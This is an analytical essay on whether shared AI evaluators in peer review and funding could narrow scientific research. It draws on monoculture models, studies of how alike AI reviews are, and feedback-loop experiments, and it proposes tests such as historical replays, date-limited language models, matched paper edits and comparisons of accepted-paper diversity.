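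In Huang's data, papers with more citations per year tended to be more disruptive, with a correlation of 0.13 for the disruption index and 0.30 for EDM. An evaluator trained to predict those citations might therefore slightly favour disruptive papers, which is the opposite of the usual worry. This could easily fail to hold in other fields, or for papers that are novel without being disruptive, since highly novel papers across the sciences tend to be cited late. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may have inherited a bias towards incremental work, and that suspicion is still reasonable, though nobody seems to have tested it.

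## How shared evaluators could narrow what gets published and studied

If most journals used the same evaluator, it could narrow research even if it were no more biased than the reviewers it replaced, because authors would lose the chance of a different verdict elsewhere. Authors may also start writing to suit the evaluator, and developers may train the next evaluator on its verdicts. Over time, this could lead to epistemic homogenisation, a loss of variety in the questions, methods and theories that researchers pursue.

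### Correlated rejection

Suppose that different review panels would give the same paper different scores, and that its average score is one standard deviation below the bar for acceptance. If the scores follow a bell curve, any one panel accepts the paper 16% of the time. An author who tries five venues with independent panels gets at least one acceptance with probability

1 − (1 − 0.16)^5 = 0.58

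Now suppose that all five venues use one deterministic evaluator, which always gives the paper its average score. The paper fails five times out of five. There are also cases in between:

| How the five venues judge the paper | Chance of at least one acceptance |
|---|---|
| Independent panels | 58% |
| Panels whose errors are half shared (half of the variance) | 41% |
| One evaluator whose error is as large as a panel's | 16% |
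| One evaluator that always gives the average score | 0% |

A shared evaluator would also stop weak papers from getting in by luck. A paper two standard deviations below the bar has about an 11% chance of getting into at least one of five independent venues. A good paper, one standard deviation above the bar, has a 16% chance of rejection at each independent venue, and a shared evaluator would prevent those rejections too. Correlated rejection therefore does harm only when the average verdict on a paper is wrong. The modified mRNA paper was published despite such a misjudgment because *Immunity* disagreed with the editors at *Nature*.

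The odds in this example would also affect what scientists choose to work on. A 58% chance of publication somewhere may justify spending a year on an unconventional project. A scientist who knows the chance is zero will probably never start the project, so there will be no rejection for anyone to study.

### Algorithmic monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, which they call "algorithmic monoculture," the overall quality of decisions can fall even if the algorithm is more accurate than any of the decision-makers. In their model, two firms choose from the same job candidates. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own ranking or a more accurate shared one.

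The same model works for journals. Suppose that two journals have one place each and that only one of three submitted papers is important. Each journal's own ranking puts the important paper first 57% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss, a journal's chance of publishing the important paper is:

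| | Other journal uses its own ranking | Other journal uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This journal uses its own ranking | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| This journal uses the shared algorithm | 46.0% | 43.7% |

Each journal does better with the algorithm, whatever the other journal does. But when both adopt it, each journal's chance of publishing the important paper falls from 44.2% to 43.7%, and the chance that neither publishes it rises from 11.6% to 12.7%. This happens because the journal that chooses second now takes the next paper on the same list, whereas its own ranking could have led it to a paper that the first journal overlooked.

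The loss in this example is small, and it may be small in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst possible loss in a hiring market of this type and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But a small overall loss could still include all of a field's unconventional work. If such work makes up 2% of submissions, losing it would hardly change the average quality.

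### A fixed number of places

Manish Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan object to examples like the one with five venues because they give each venue a fixed bar for acceptance. Under a fixed bar, independent panels accept more papers in total than a shared evaluator does, so the comparison gives the independent panels extra places. If the number of places is fixed, the same number of papers gets in either way, and a paper that narrowly misses at one venue may rank near the top at the next.

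This objection applies fully to a funder with a fixed budget and fairly well to a conference that accepts about 30% of its submissions every year. It applies less well to online journals, which can publish any number of papers. Even where it holds, a shared evaluator can change which papers get in. Hedden and Raghavan give an example with two firms and three candidates that works equally well for venues and papers. One venue ranks the papers A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. With one place each, they publish A and C and leave out B, which both ranked second.

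Hedden and Raghavan use examples like this to show that varied evaluators exclude people too. For unconventional research, though, the example supports having varied evaluators. Paper C got in because one venue ranked it best of the three, although the other ranked it worst. A divisive paper needs one venue to rate it highly, and in a field with a single evaluator it has only one chance of that.

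Whether a shared evaluator would shut out a whole category of work depends on how biased it is. Hedden and Raghavan point out that if every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, choosing one algorithm for everybody guarantees that some group gets nothing, whereas using a mixture of algorithms gives each group a chance. If no algorithm is that extreme, a single shared algorithm can't exclude an entire group, though a mixture still could by bad luck. They add that bias in one algorithm is easier to detect and correct than biases scattered among many decision-makers. This gives AI evaluators an advantage over human reviewers, provided somebody looks for the bias.

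Hedden and Raghavan also argue that one evaluator can be better than many if it combines their information. They simulated firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates, whom each firm could judge only imperfectly. Firms with independent judgments chose better candidates than firms sharing one equally accurate judgment, but firms that shared the average of all the judgments did best. An evaluator trained on thousands of reviewers' scores resembles that average. However, the simulated errors were independent and averaged out to zero. Averaging would not remove any prejudice that reviewers share, so the shared evaluator would apply it at every venue.

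### How alike AI reviews are

The damage from correlated rejection depends on how often evaluators make the same errors, but researchers have so far mostly measured how similar their reviews are.

Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review 60 ICLR papers and compared the reviews using embeddings. The average similarity between two reviews of the same paper was 0.882 for the AI reviews and 0.811 for the human ones. The AI reviews also repeated phrases from paper to paper. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of the papers it reviewed, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores.

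Two accurate reviewers would also give similar scores, so a correlation of 0.49 could partly reflect agreement about quality. The low correlation with human scores suggests that the models share some scoring tendencies that human reviewers don't. With 60 papers, though, these correlations have margins of error of about 0.2 or more.

Baumann and colleagues argue that human reviewers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, whereas AI models trained on similar data tend to make the same ones. The difference is probably smaller than this suggests, because human reviewers also share prejudices. Hedden and Raghavan make the same point about hiring managers.

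The pattern also appears outside computer science. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers published in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, came from three different companies. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. By another measure, one AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's points, about the same as a second human reviewer did (26%). So a panel loses little variety by adding one AI reviewer, as AAAI did, but could lose a good deal if all its reviewers are AI.

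It's unclear whether training on past reviews makes this better or worse. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports that fine-tuned reviewer models scored only 0.01 to 0.02 on a measure of review diversity, compared with up to 0.25 for other AI systems, 0.31 for the paper's own system and 0.43 for human committees. But in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on ICLR reviews wrote two to three times more varied reviews of the same paper than general-purpose models did. The two studies measured variety differently and got opposite results, so neither result should count for much yet.

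All of these comparisons use reviews that researchers generated for the purpose. *Twice-Told Critiques* measures real reviews over time. For each pair of reviews of the same paper, it computes

overlap = problems raised by both / problems raised by the shorter list

At ICLR, the average overlap between the problems raised in two reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. If one review raises five problems and another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is 1/5, or 20%. Each reviewer raised slightly more problems in 2027, but a paper's third review raised an average of 5.46 problems that the other two had not, down from 6.12.

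AI use seems to explain part of this rise. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more when a detector flagged both as machine-written than when it flagged neither. A shared writing style can explain only some of this gap, because human reviews overlapped less than one point more after a language model rewrote them. But overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Either the detector misses a lot of AI use, or reviewers are becoming more alike for some other reason.

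Even in 2027, most of the problems one reviewer raised in a review were problems another reviewer hadn't raised. Overlap in criticisms also differs from overlap in verdicts. Two reviewers could reject a paper for different reasons, or list the same faults and disagree about whether they matter. None of these studies measures how often evaluators wrongly reject the same paper, which is the relevant measure of correlated rejection.

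### Writing for the evaluator

Authors adapt to whoever judges them, and AI makes this easy. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite 60 papers in response to AI reviews, the papers' abstracts and introductions became 6.5% more alike on average (similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529). The rewriting involved no new experiments, so this shows convergence in how authors present research, not in what they study. It could still hurt authors who present ideas in unusual ways.

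Training an idea generator on an evaluator's preferences could also change which research people do. Scientific Thinker, for example, reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up study. It was trained on 4,000 such papers, with a small version of Scientific Judge rewarding each idea for the share of rival ideas it beat. This reward gives no credit for being different from the other ideas, so it encourages variety only until training has identified which kind wins.

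Tong and colleagues asked three other language models which ideas had more potential impact and took the majority vote. The larger Scientific Thinker model beat its untrained version on 81.5% of 200 papers from the training period and 83.0% of 200 later ones. Its average win rate against GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 30.3% to 54.2%.

A general-purpose model's preferences were enough to produce most of the improvement, without consensus training. When Tong and colleagues took the reward from the same small model before it had learned to predict citations, the idea generator still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time. The ideas that won under one small model's preferences also won with judges from three other companies, which is further evidence that AI evaluators have similar preferences. Those preferences might well be good, but nobody has carried out the studies that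 the ideas propose.

The ideas may well have become more alike, because the reward favours whatever kind of idea wins most reliably and every idea starts from a paper that was already popular. Win rates can't show whether this happened, since the judges looked at each pair separately. A laboratory that relied on such a system would keep getting plausible follow-ups to the year's most cited work. If many laboratories did so, they would presumably end up studying the same topics, unless they gave the system neglected papers to start from.

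### Training on earlier verdicts

Evaluators may also learn from verdicts that earlier evaluators helped produce. ICLR publishes its reviews, and developers train models on them, so machine-written reviews from one year can end up in the next model's training data.

Ho and colleagues simulated this loop. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on official ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it review the 2024 submissions. Then they trained successors on sets of 2024 reviews in which the model had written 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the reviews. All the successors reviewed the same 2,000 papers.

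| | Only official reviews | Only AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that were a 6 | 33.4% | 40.0% |
| Share of ratings that were a 3 | 20.1% | 11.2% |
| Difference between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.142 |

The successors gave more middling ratings. Among papers that official reviewers had rated 3, the share that the model rated 5 or 6 rose from 54.7% to 68.5%. This shift mostly helps weak papers, but it could also hurt unconventional ones, because when an evaluator gives nearly everything a 5 or 6, small differences in presentation decide which papers are accepted.

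Most of the change in ratings appeared once AI reviews made up a third of the reviews in the training data. The share at ICLR 2026 was 21%, so the experiment isn't far from current conditions. A second round of training made the effect stronger. When that round used only AI reviews, models whose predecessor had trained on some AI reviews wrote reviews of the same paper that differed from one another 7.9% less than those of models whose predecessor had trained on none. But when the second round used only official reviews, the earlier exposure had almost no effect. This suggests that the damage is reversible as long as developers can still find reviews written by people.

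The experiment used one small model and one conference, and a change in embeddings can reflect a change of style rather than judgment. Ho and colleagues also note that more variety doesn't necessarily mean better reviews.

Evaluators trained on journal tiers could create a different feedback loop that would be harder to notice. Suppose top journals use a model to fast-reject papers, and it rejects a good one that then appears in a lower-tier journal. When developers train the next version on recent publications, that paper is labeled as lower-tier work, so the earlier rejection counts as correct. The model's measured accuracy would even improve, because it would partly be predicting the results of its own decisions. Citation counts could be skewed in the same way, since papers in less visible journals tend to attract fewer readers.

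### Why a field needs some unlikely bets

A loss of variety would matter because a scientific community can do better by spreading its effort over rival approaches, even when everyone agrees which one is most likely to be right. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this argument in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990).

Suppose that ten teams want to cure a disease. Hypothesis A about its cause is 70% likely to be true and hypothesis B is 30% likely. A team that works on the true hypothesis has a 30% chance of finding a cure, and a team that works on the false one has none. If all ten teams choose A, the chance that at least one succeeds is

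0.7 × (1 − 0.7^10) = 0.68

If seven choose A and three choose B, it is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7^7) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7^3) = 0.84

Yet a team's own chance of success is 21% with A and only 9% with B. An evaluator that scores proposals one at a time would correctly rank every A proposal above every B proposal. But a field that funded only its top ten proposals would have a worse chance of a cure than one that also funded some B proposals. Human panels that score proposals separately make the same mistake, but they disagree enough that some B proposals get funded.

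Another philosopher, Kevin Zollman, studied how a community can give up on the better option too early. Suppose doctors are testing two treatments and sharing all their results, and the better one does badly in the first few trials by chance. Everybody switches to the other treatment and nobody collects more data on the better one, so the mistake is never corrected. If doctors share less, some of them keep testing the better treatment longer and might discover that the early results were bad luck.

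Hedden and Raghavan apply this reasoning to algorithms and call it perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. In their model, 1,000 people choose one after another between two options, always taking the one with the better record so far. Either everyone sees all the earlier results, or people are split into groups and see only their own group's results. The combined results of the separate groups identify the better option more reliably, and having more groups improves reliability further. They also prove that separate groups have this advantage whenever the process runs long enough.

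Hedden and Raghavan also give reasons why the problem may be milder in practice. A small minority who ignore the algorithm or enjoy taking risks can produce enough information for everybody. Karikó's colleagues with money to spare were a minority of this kind. In hiring, a fixed number of places also forces some exploration, because two firms can't employ the same person, so one has to go further down the list. When they simulated this, using a variety of algorithms still beat using a single algorithm of the same quality. But a single algorithm that pooled all the initial information did better overall and left observers about as well informed.

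Research is only partly like hiring. Two journals can't publish the same paper, but a hundred teams can work on the same topic, so researchers don't have to turn to lower-ranked ideas when others take the top ones. Competition may still push some of them to do so. Hedden and Raghavan expect that drug companies with the same algorithm would avoid pursuing the same compound, because only one of them could patent it. Scientists who want credit for a discovery have a similar reason to avoid crowded topics. But that incentive works only if a team with a neglected approach can still get funding and publish its results.

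### Two simulations of a narrowing field

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulate what happens when a whole community takes advice from one AI system. Each of 100 research teams makes 20 two-option decisions about its methods, such as which animal model to use or how to analyse the data. In the main version, the value of each decision depends on nine of the others, so a choice that helps one team may hurt another. A team can improve by trying changes within its own expertise, by copying a more successful neighbour, or by asking the AI. The AI advises on ten of the decisions and recommends whatever the most successful team is doing.

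The AI reduced the variety of the teams' approaches by 25% on average. Whether this did harm depended on the problem. If the AI's ten decisions were largely independent of the other ten, moderate use of the AI left the community with better research strategies than it would have found alone. If the two sets of decisions depended more on each other, the AI helped little at best, and heavy use made the results worse. The best team's data analysis isn't much use to a team with a different animal model, and asking for advice takes time that the team could have spent exploring.

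Communities with broad expertise suffered most. Their AI users made faster progress at first but often ended up behind communities without AI, because they settled on a good approach before anybody found a better one. Measuring such a system's effect in its first few years might therefore be misleading. An AI that tailored its advice to each team did better on entangled problems and, when teams used it in moderation, preserved or slightly increased variety.

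This simulation concerns AI that helps scientists do research, not AI that evaluates it. The simulated teams take the AI's advice only if it improves their own results, whereas authors can't ignore a rejection. On the other hand, the simulated AI advises everyone to copy the same team, while an evaluator could in principle reward several approaches at once. The simulation supports the general point that uniform guidance can speed up a field at first and leave it worse off later, but its figures don't carry over to peer review.

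A second simulation does concern reviewers, though human ones. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, examine reciprocal reviewing, a rule at several AI conferences under which authors who submit more papers must review more. The simulated community has five prolific scientists, who submit about 20 papers each per round, and 95 others, who submit about two. Each scientist's weight in the assignment of reviews is

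weight = 1 + ρ × number of papers submitted

where ρ sets the strength of the rule. With ρ at zero, the five prolific scientists write 5% of the reviews. With ρ at 3, they write about 31%. Reviewers prefer papers close to their own interests, and an author's interests shift towards the papers that get accepted. The stronger the rule, the more tightly the accepted papers clustered around a few established tastes.

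Lu and colleagues call this an "illustrative existence proof", not a prediction, because they chose the settings by hand and reduced all of science to a two-dimensional map. But the same mechanism could affect consensus training. A scientist who publishes ten times as many papers as a colleague makes roughly ten times as many citations, so training an evaluator on citations gives more weight to prolific authors' preferences. If many venues adopted that evaluator, the same preferences would influence nearly every decision, which is more concentration than any setting in the simulation produces.

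### Fields that narrowed without AI evaluators

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), later accepted by *Nature*, is the largest study of AI and the range of scientific topics. It is about AI research tools and covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations, or roughly 1.6 times as many per paper. But AI-assisted work as a whole covered a narrower range of topics and led to less follow-on engagement between researchers.

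This study attributes the narrowing to how scientists choose questions, not to reviewing, though people sometimes cite it as evidence about AI reviewers. AI tools need data, so the scientists who use them gravitate towards questions with plenty of it. That could happen even if every journal had fair human reviewers. The study also spans several eras of AI, most of them before language models could review a paper. The advantages it reports for individual scientists are associations, and may exist because more ambitious or better-funded scientists adopted AI sooner.

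*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) seems to contradict that result, because it finds that research using AI scores higher on both novelty and citations. Both results could be true. If a hundred laboratories apply the same new method to the same large dataset, each paper may combine ideas that earlier papers rarely combined, while the hundred papers together cover very little ground. An evaluator that checks the novelty of each paper separately would not detect this narrow coverage.

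Evaluators didn't start this narrowing, but they could reinforce it. If AI-assisted papers collect more citations, an evaluator trained on recent citations could learn to favour the data-rich topics those papers cover.

Research topics can narrow considerably without AI reviewers, as they have in computer science. Lu and colleagues analysed the keywords of 7.2 million papers to measure how unevenly researchers' attention was spread. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It stayed flat from 1990 until 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 over the next eight years. More than half of the researchers who switched subfields moved into AI. Most of this happened before reviewers had language models that could judge a paper,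 so a fall in variety after a conference adopts an AI evaluator would not, on its own, show that the evaluator caused it.

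## Tests that would show whether automated review narrows science

Most of the evidence so far correlates AI scores with how papers later fared, often using models whose training data may have included those outcomes. Four kinds of test could provide better evidence. Replaying old decisions and editing papers in matched pairs would show whether an evaluator undervalues unconventional work. Deciding on the same pool of submissions twice, or running a randomised trial, would show whether using the evaluator changes what gets accepted. Researchers have already tried parts of all four. Designs below with no credited author are new suggestions.

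### Replaying old submissions

In a historical replay, researchers have an evaluator score every submission that a conference or funder received in some past year, with no information about what happened later. They then compare the scores with how the work turned out.

The most useful test compares novel and conventional papers that got the same score. If an evaluator gave both kinds a 6, it undervalued the novel papers if they later did better than the conventional ones, and overvalued them if they did worse. Running the same comparison on the original human scores would show whether the evaluator is any worse than the reviewers it would replace. Both comparisons should measure the average outcome and the share of big successes, since a group of risky papers can have a high average even though most of them fail.

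The replay has to include papers that failed and that everybody forgot. In this invented example, leaving them out reverses the result:

| Papers that the evaluator scored 6 | Novel | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 200 | 1,000 |
| Later became important | 8 (4%) | 50 (5%) |
| Papers that researchers can still trace | 80 | 800 |
| Important papers as a share of those traced | 10% | 6% |

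The evaluator slightly overrated the novel papers. But if authors abandon failed novel papers more often than failed conventional ones, a researcher who looks only at traceable papers will conclude that the evaluator badly underrated the novel ones.

*ReviewGuard* comes closest to a replay, but it covers only some of the rejected papers. It started with 10,253 papers that machine learning conferences had rejected and matched 2,365 of them (23%) to later publications. Its main results cover only the 1,000 most cited of those. It leaves an evaluation with a historical information cutoff to future work.

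Acceptance also affects the outcome, because a paper at a leading conference gets more readers. Comparing accepted papers only with accepted papers, and rejected papers only with rejected papers, would remove most of this distortion.

### Leakage

A current model can't do a fair replay because its training data includes information about which papers became influential, a problem called leakage. For example, the 2013 word2vec paper is now one of the most famous in its field, and the training data of a model trained on the modern internet would include text about its influence.

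Hiding citation counts doesn't solve the problem. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) tested whether how well language models remember a paper correlates with its citations. The correlation was 0.19 for 134 papers from 2024, most of which had two citations or fewer when the models' training data ended, and 0.06 for papers from 2023. The sample is small, but the result suggests that models pick up early attention to a paper before it shows in the citation record.

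Telling a model to forget doesn't work either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) gave nine models 470 forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before a certain date. If the instruction had worked, the models would have done equally well on questions settled before and after their training ended, but they didn't.

Researchers can instead test a model only on papers that appeared after its training ended, but developers' stated cutoffs are unreliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When a prompt suggested a cutoff of November 2023, the model produced information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November, which officials had announced only a week before. The model's release date is a safer limit, since its training can't include anything later.

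*ReviewGuard* reports a check of this kind. The rank correlation between its model's ratings and later citations was 0.65 for 218 papers that became public after the base model's cutoff, and 0.79 for a random slice of papers. The lower correlation for the newer papers could be a sign of leakage, but those papers had also had less time to collect citations. The figures need checking too, because the correlation for all 2,365 papers was 0.61, and a random slice should be close to that.

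### Language models that stop at a date

The cleanest solution is to train a language model only on text from before a given date, and several groups have now done so.

*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve models with yearly training cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, built to test financial forecasts without hindsight. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes models that can converse and follow instructions, each trained only on data from before its cutoff. Other groups have used much earlier cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on English text from 1700 to 1913, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents from before 1931.

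| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Size of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion word fragments |
| talkie | End of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |
| DatedGPT | Every year from 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion each | About 100 billion each |

Modern information can leak even into these models. Old books in digital libraries carry modern catalogue notes and introductions, and some documents have the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, but talkie still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. More can get in when developers train a model to follow instructions. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to grade talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles after this training. To avoid the problem, Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM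 on answers made up almost entirely of words from the historical passages they were based on.

Researchers can check whether a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff date by measuring how well it predicts descriptions of events from different years. Luo and colleagues did this with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The date-limited models predicted descriptions of events after their cutoffs less well than earlier ones, while a modern Llama model predicted all periods about equally well. For a replay of computer science papers, *ExAnte* (2025) offers a more direct check. It asks a model to name notable papers on a topic from before a set date, and counts any paper that came out later as a leak.

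The DatedGPT models are the best fit for replaying a conference. Authors submitted papers to ICLR 2021 in the autumn of 2020, so a researcher could take the model with the 2019 cutoff and train it on reviews and citations from before 2020. The training labels need a cutoff too. If a 2017 paper has 3,000 citations today but had 40 at the end of 2019, only the 40 should count. Researchers can rebuild the earlier count because databases record when each citing paper appeared. More than five years of outcomes are now available for the ICLR submissions.

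The main weakness of date-limited models is that they are not very capable. On a set of easy school science questions, talkie scored 56% and TypewriterLM 43%, compared with 77% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size. Some of the gap arises because the questions assume modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues found that removing anachronistic questions roughly halved the gap between talkie and an otherwise identical model trained on web text. But a model with 1.3 billion parameters may be unable to judge research at all, in which case its scores would show no bias against novelty simply because they were close to random. A replay that finds no bias should therefore count against the worry only if the evaluator also predicts outcomes reasonably well. Testing a modern model of the same size, with the same later training, would help show how much of any difference comes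 from leakage.

The older models could be tested on famous cases. TypewriterLM's cutoff, for instance, falls just before Michael Polanyi published his theory of adsorption in 1914, so it could assess a translation of the paper. But one success would be little evidence of how the evaluator treats the many unconventional papers that were wrong. Researchers also can't safely ask a later model to imitate an earlier one. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well language models represent the past and found that talkie, although trained entirely on old text, was only modestly good at writing in the style of a specified decade.

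A conference could avoid the weak models and nearly all of the leakage by having today's best evaluators score every submission, sealing the scores, and opening them in 2031 and 2036. This would cost very little. But the results would arrive long after many venues had decided whether to use AI evaluators, and would apply to models that nobody used any more.

### Matched edits

A faster test is to give an evaluator two versions of the same paper that differ only in how far they depart from the field's accepted theory. Any difference in score must then come from that departure.

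Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, developed a similar method for a different purpose. They had a language model damage the reasoning in 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing, for example by adding a conclusion that the results didn't support. Each edit had to affect the paper's soundness, change nothing else and read plausibly, and the edits had to be varied. They also made control versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling in place of American. None of the AI reviewers they tested reacted significantly more to the damaged reasoning than to the harmless changes. Those reviewers used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

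A test for bias against unconventional work would replace the damaged reasoning with a departure from the paradigm, which is hard to do without changing something else. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) altered papers' contributions by inserting exaggerated claims to be first and deleting citations to closely related work. A reviewer should mark such a paper down, so this tests whether reviewers catch overclaiming, not how they treat novelty.

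A good way to test an AI reviewer is to give it two versions of a paper that differ only in their result. In one, the experiment supports an accepted theory, and in the other it contradicts the theory by the same margin. The methods, sample size and writing are identical, so the reviewer can't fairly call one experiment less rigorous than the other. The psychologist Michael Mahoney used this approach to study human reviewers in the 1970s.

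Even here, an unbiased evaluator could reasonably trust the two results to different degrees. Suppose the theory is 95% likely to be right. If it is wrong, the experiment will show this 80% of the time, and if it is right, the experiment will wrongly contradict it 5% of the time. After a contradicting result, the chance that the theory is wrong is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.46

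so the result is still more likely than not to be a false alarm. But it has moved the chance by 41 points, whereas a supporting result would raise confidence in the theory by only 4 points, from 95% to 99%. The contradicting paper is therefore less likely to be right and more important to publish. A single overall score would mix these up. The evaluator should instead give separate scores for the soundness of the methods, the chance that the result will hold up, and its importance. A lower score for soundness would be clear evidence of bias, since the methods are the same.

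The same difficulty came up in a dispute about human reviewers. Edzard Ernst had written about an experiment that compared how reviewers rated a conventional and an unconventional treatment for obesity. Green objected in *Biased Reviewers?* that the reviewers knew one treatment was unconventional, and asked whether there was any scientific reason to expect it to work. If there wasn't, the treatments differed in plausibility as well as convention, and reviewers could have been justified in rating the unconventional one lower.

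Writing style can also affect scores. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers without any new research, AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points. If a person wrote the conventional version and a model wrote the unconventional one, the model's style could hide a real penalty for unconventional work. The same writer should therefore produce both. Unpublished papers would also be safer, because an evaluator that has memorized a published original may score it higher.

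Specialists who don't know the purpose of the study should then check that the two versions are equally rigorous and clear. In Dycke and Gurevych's check, human annotators judged that 79% of the edits changed only the intended element. Edits to a paper's relation to its field would probably change something else more often.

The number of papers required is modest. If the difference in score between two versions typically varies by about one point from paper to paper (its standard deviation), the number of pairs needed to detect an average penalty of 0.2 points is

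n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.2² = 196

Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the penalty if it exists.

A consistent penalty larger than the effect of harmless edits would be strong evidence for the worry. No penalty would be weaker evidence against it, partly because the evaluator may not have detected the change. Dycke and Gurevych guarded against a similar problem by including a simulated reviewer that always mentioned the inserted flaw. Its reviews changed by 1.7 times the usual variation between harmless versions, while those of the best real system changed by 0.13 times. A study of unconventional work should likewise show that the evaluator can identify which version contradicts the theory.

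The larger limitation is that a clean edit can change only part of what makes research unconventional. A new approach often has unfamiliar terms, few earlier papers and no standard tests. An edit that holds all of these fixed produces a conventional paper with a surprising result. Matched edits can therefore detect a bias against results that contradict the paradigm, but they can't rule out a bias against novel or disruptive work.

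### Deciding the same pool twice

The next test compares whole sets of accepted papers instead of individual scores. From all the submissions to one conference, the human committee accepts its usual share, and an AI evaluator separately accepts the same number. Researchers then compare the topics, methods and novelty of the two sets.

The number of accepted papers has to be the same because AI reviewers can be extremely lenient. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that using the models' ratings directly, with thresholds for each level of acceptance, would have let in 95.8% of the papers that humans had rejected. A conference that accepted almost everything would have a very diverse programme simply because it rejected so little. The evaluator should therefore rank the papers, and the test should take the top of the ranking. Many AI scores are tied, so the ranking may need to use average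 scores from several runs.

Topic entropy is a convenient measure of spread. If p is the share of accepted papers on each topic, then

H = −Σ p × ln p

The value e^H is easier to interpret. It is the effective number of topics, meaning the number of equally common topics that would give the same entropy. Suppose the committee and the AI evaluator each accept 20 papers from the same pool:

| Topic | Committee | AI evaluator |
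|---|---|---|
| Language models | 8 | 14 |
| Computer vision | 6 | 4 |
| Robotics | 4 | 2 |
| Learning theory | 2 | 0 |
| Effective number of topics | 3.6 | 2.2 |

For the committee, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so H is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28, and e^1.28 is 3.6. For the AI evaluator, H is 0.80, and e^0.80 is 2.2. Five papers on each topic would have given a value of 4.

This measure treats all topics as equally different and doesn't capture variation within them. For example, twenty papers on four topics could all use the same method. Researchers should therefore repeat the calculation for methods and count how many accepted papers come from the most novel tenth of submissions. They should set the list of topics in advance, because merging or splitting categories can change the result.

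Two human committees would also choose different papers, so the comparison needs a second committee working independently on at least part of the pool. If the committees' sets had 3.6 and 3.3 effective topics and the AI's had 2.2, the result would support the worry that AI review narrows science. A result of 3.4 for the AI's set would count against that worry, as would the AI choosing more of the most novel papers than either committee did. But a narrower set isn't necessarily worse, because the papers on language models may have been the best. Only their later records, or blind ratings by people outside the dispute, could show whether they were.

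Existing studies have compared human and AI scores, but not how varied the accepted papers would be under each. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) had three language models review 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. All three gave higher ratings to accepted papers than to rejected ones, but the OpenAI and Claude models rated papers chosen for talks comparatively harshly. The study matched its papers by topic, so it is a poor test of whether AI evaluators prefer some topics to others. Baumann and colleagues compared how well human and AI scores predicted ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers. The chance of ranking an accepted paper above a rejected one was 82% for the human scores and 71% for the AI scores. An AI evaluator would therefore pick a noticeably different set of papers, though the human scores had an advantage because the committee used them to decide.

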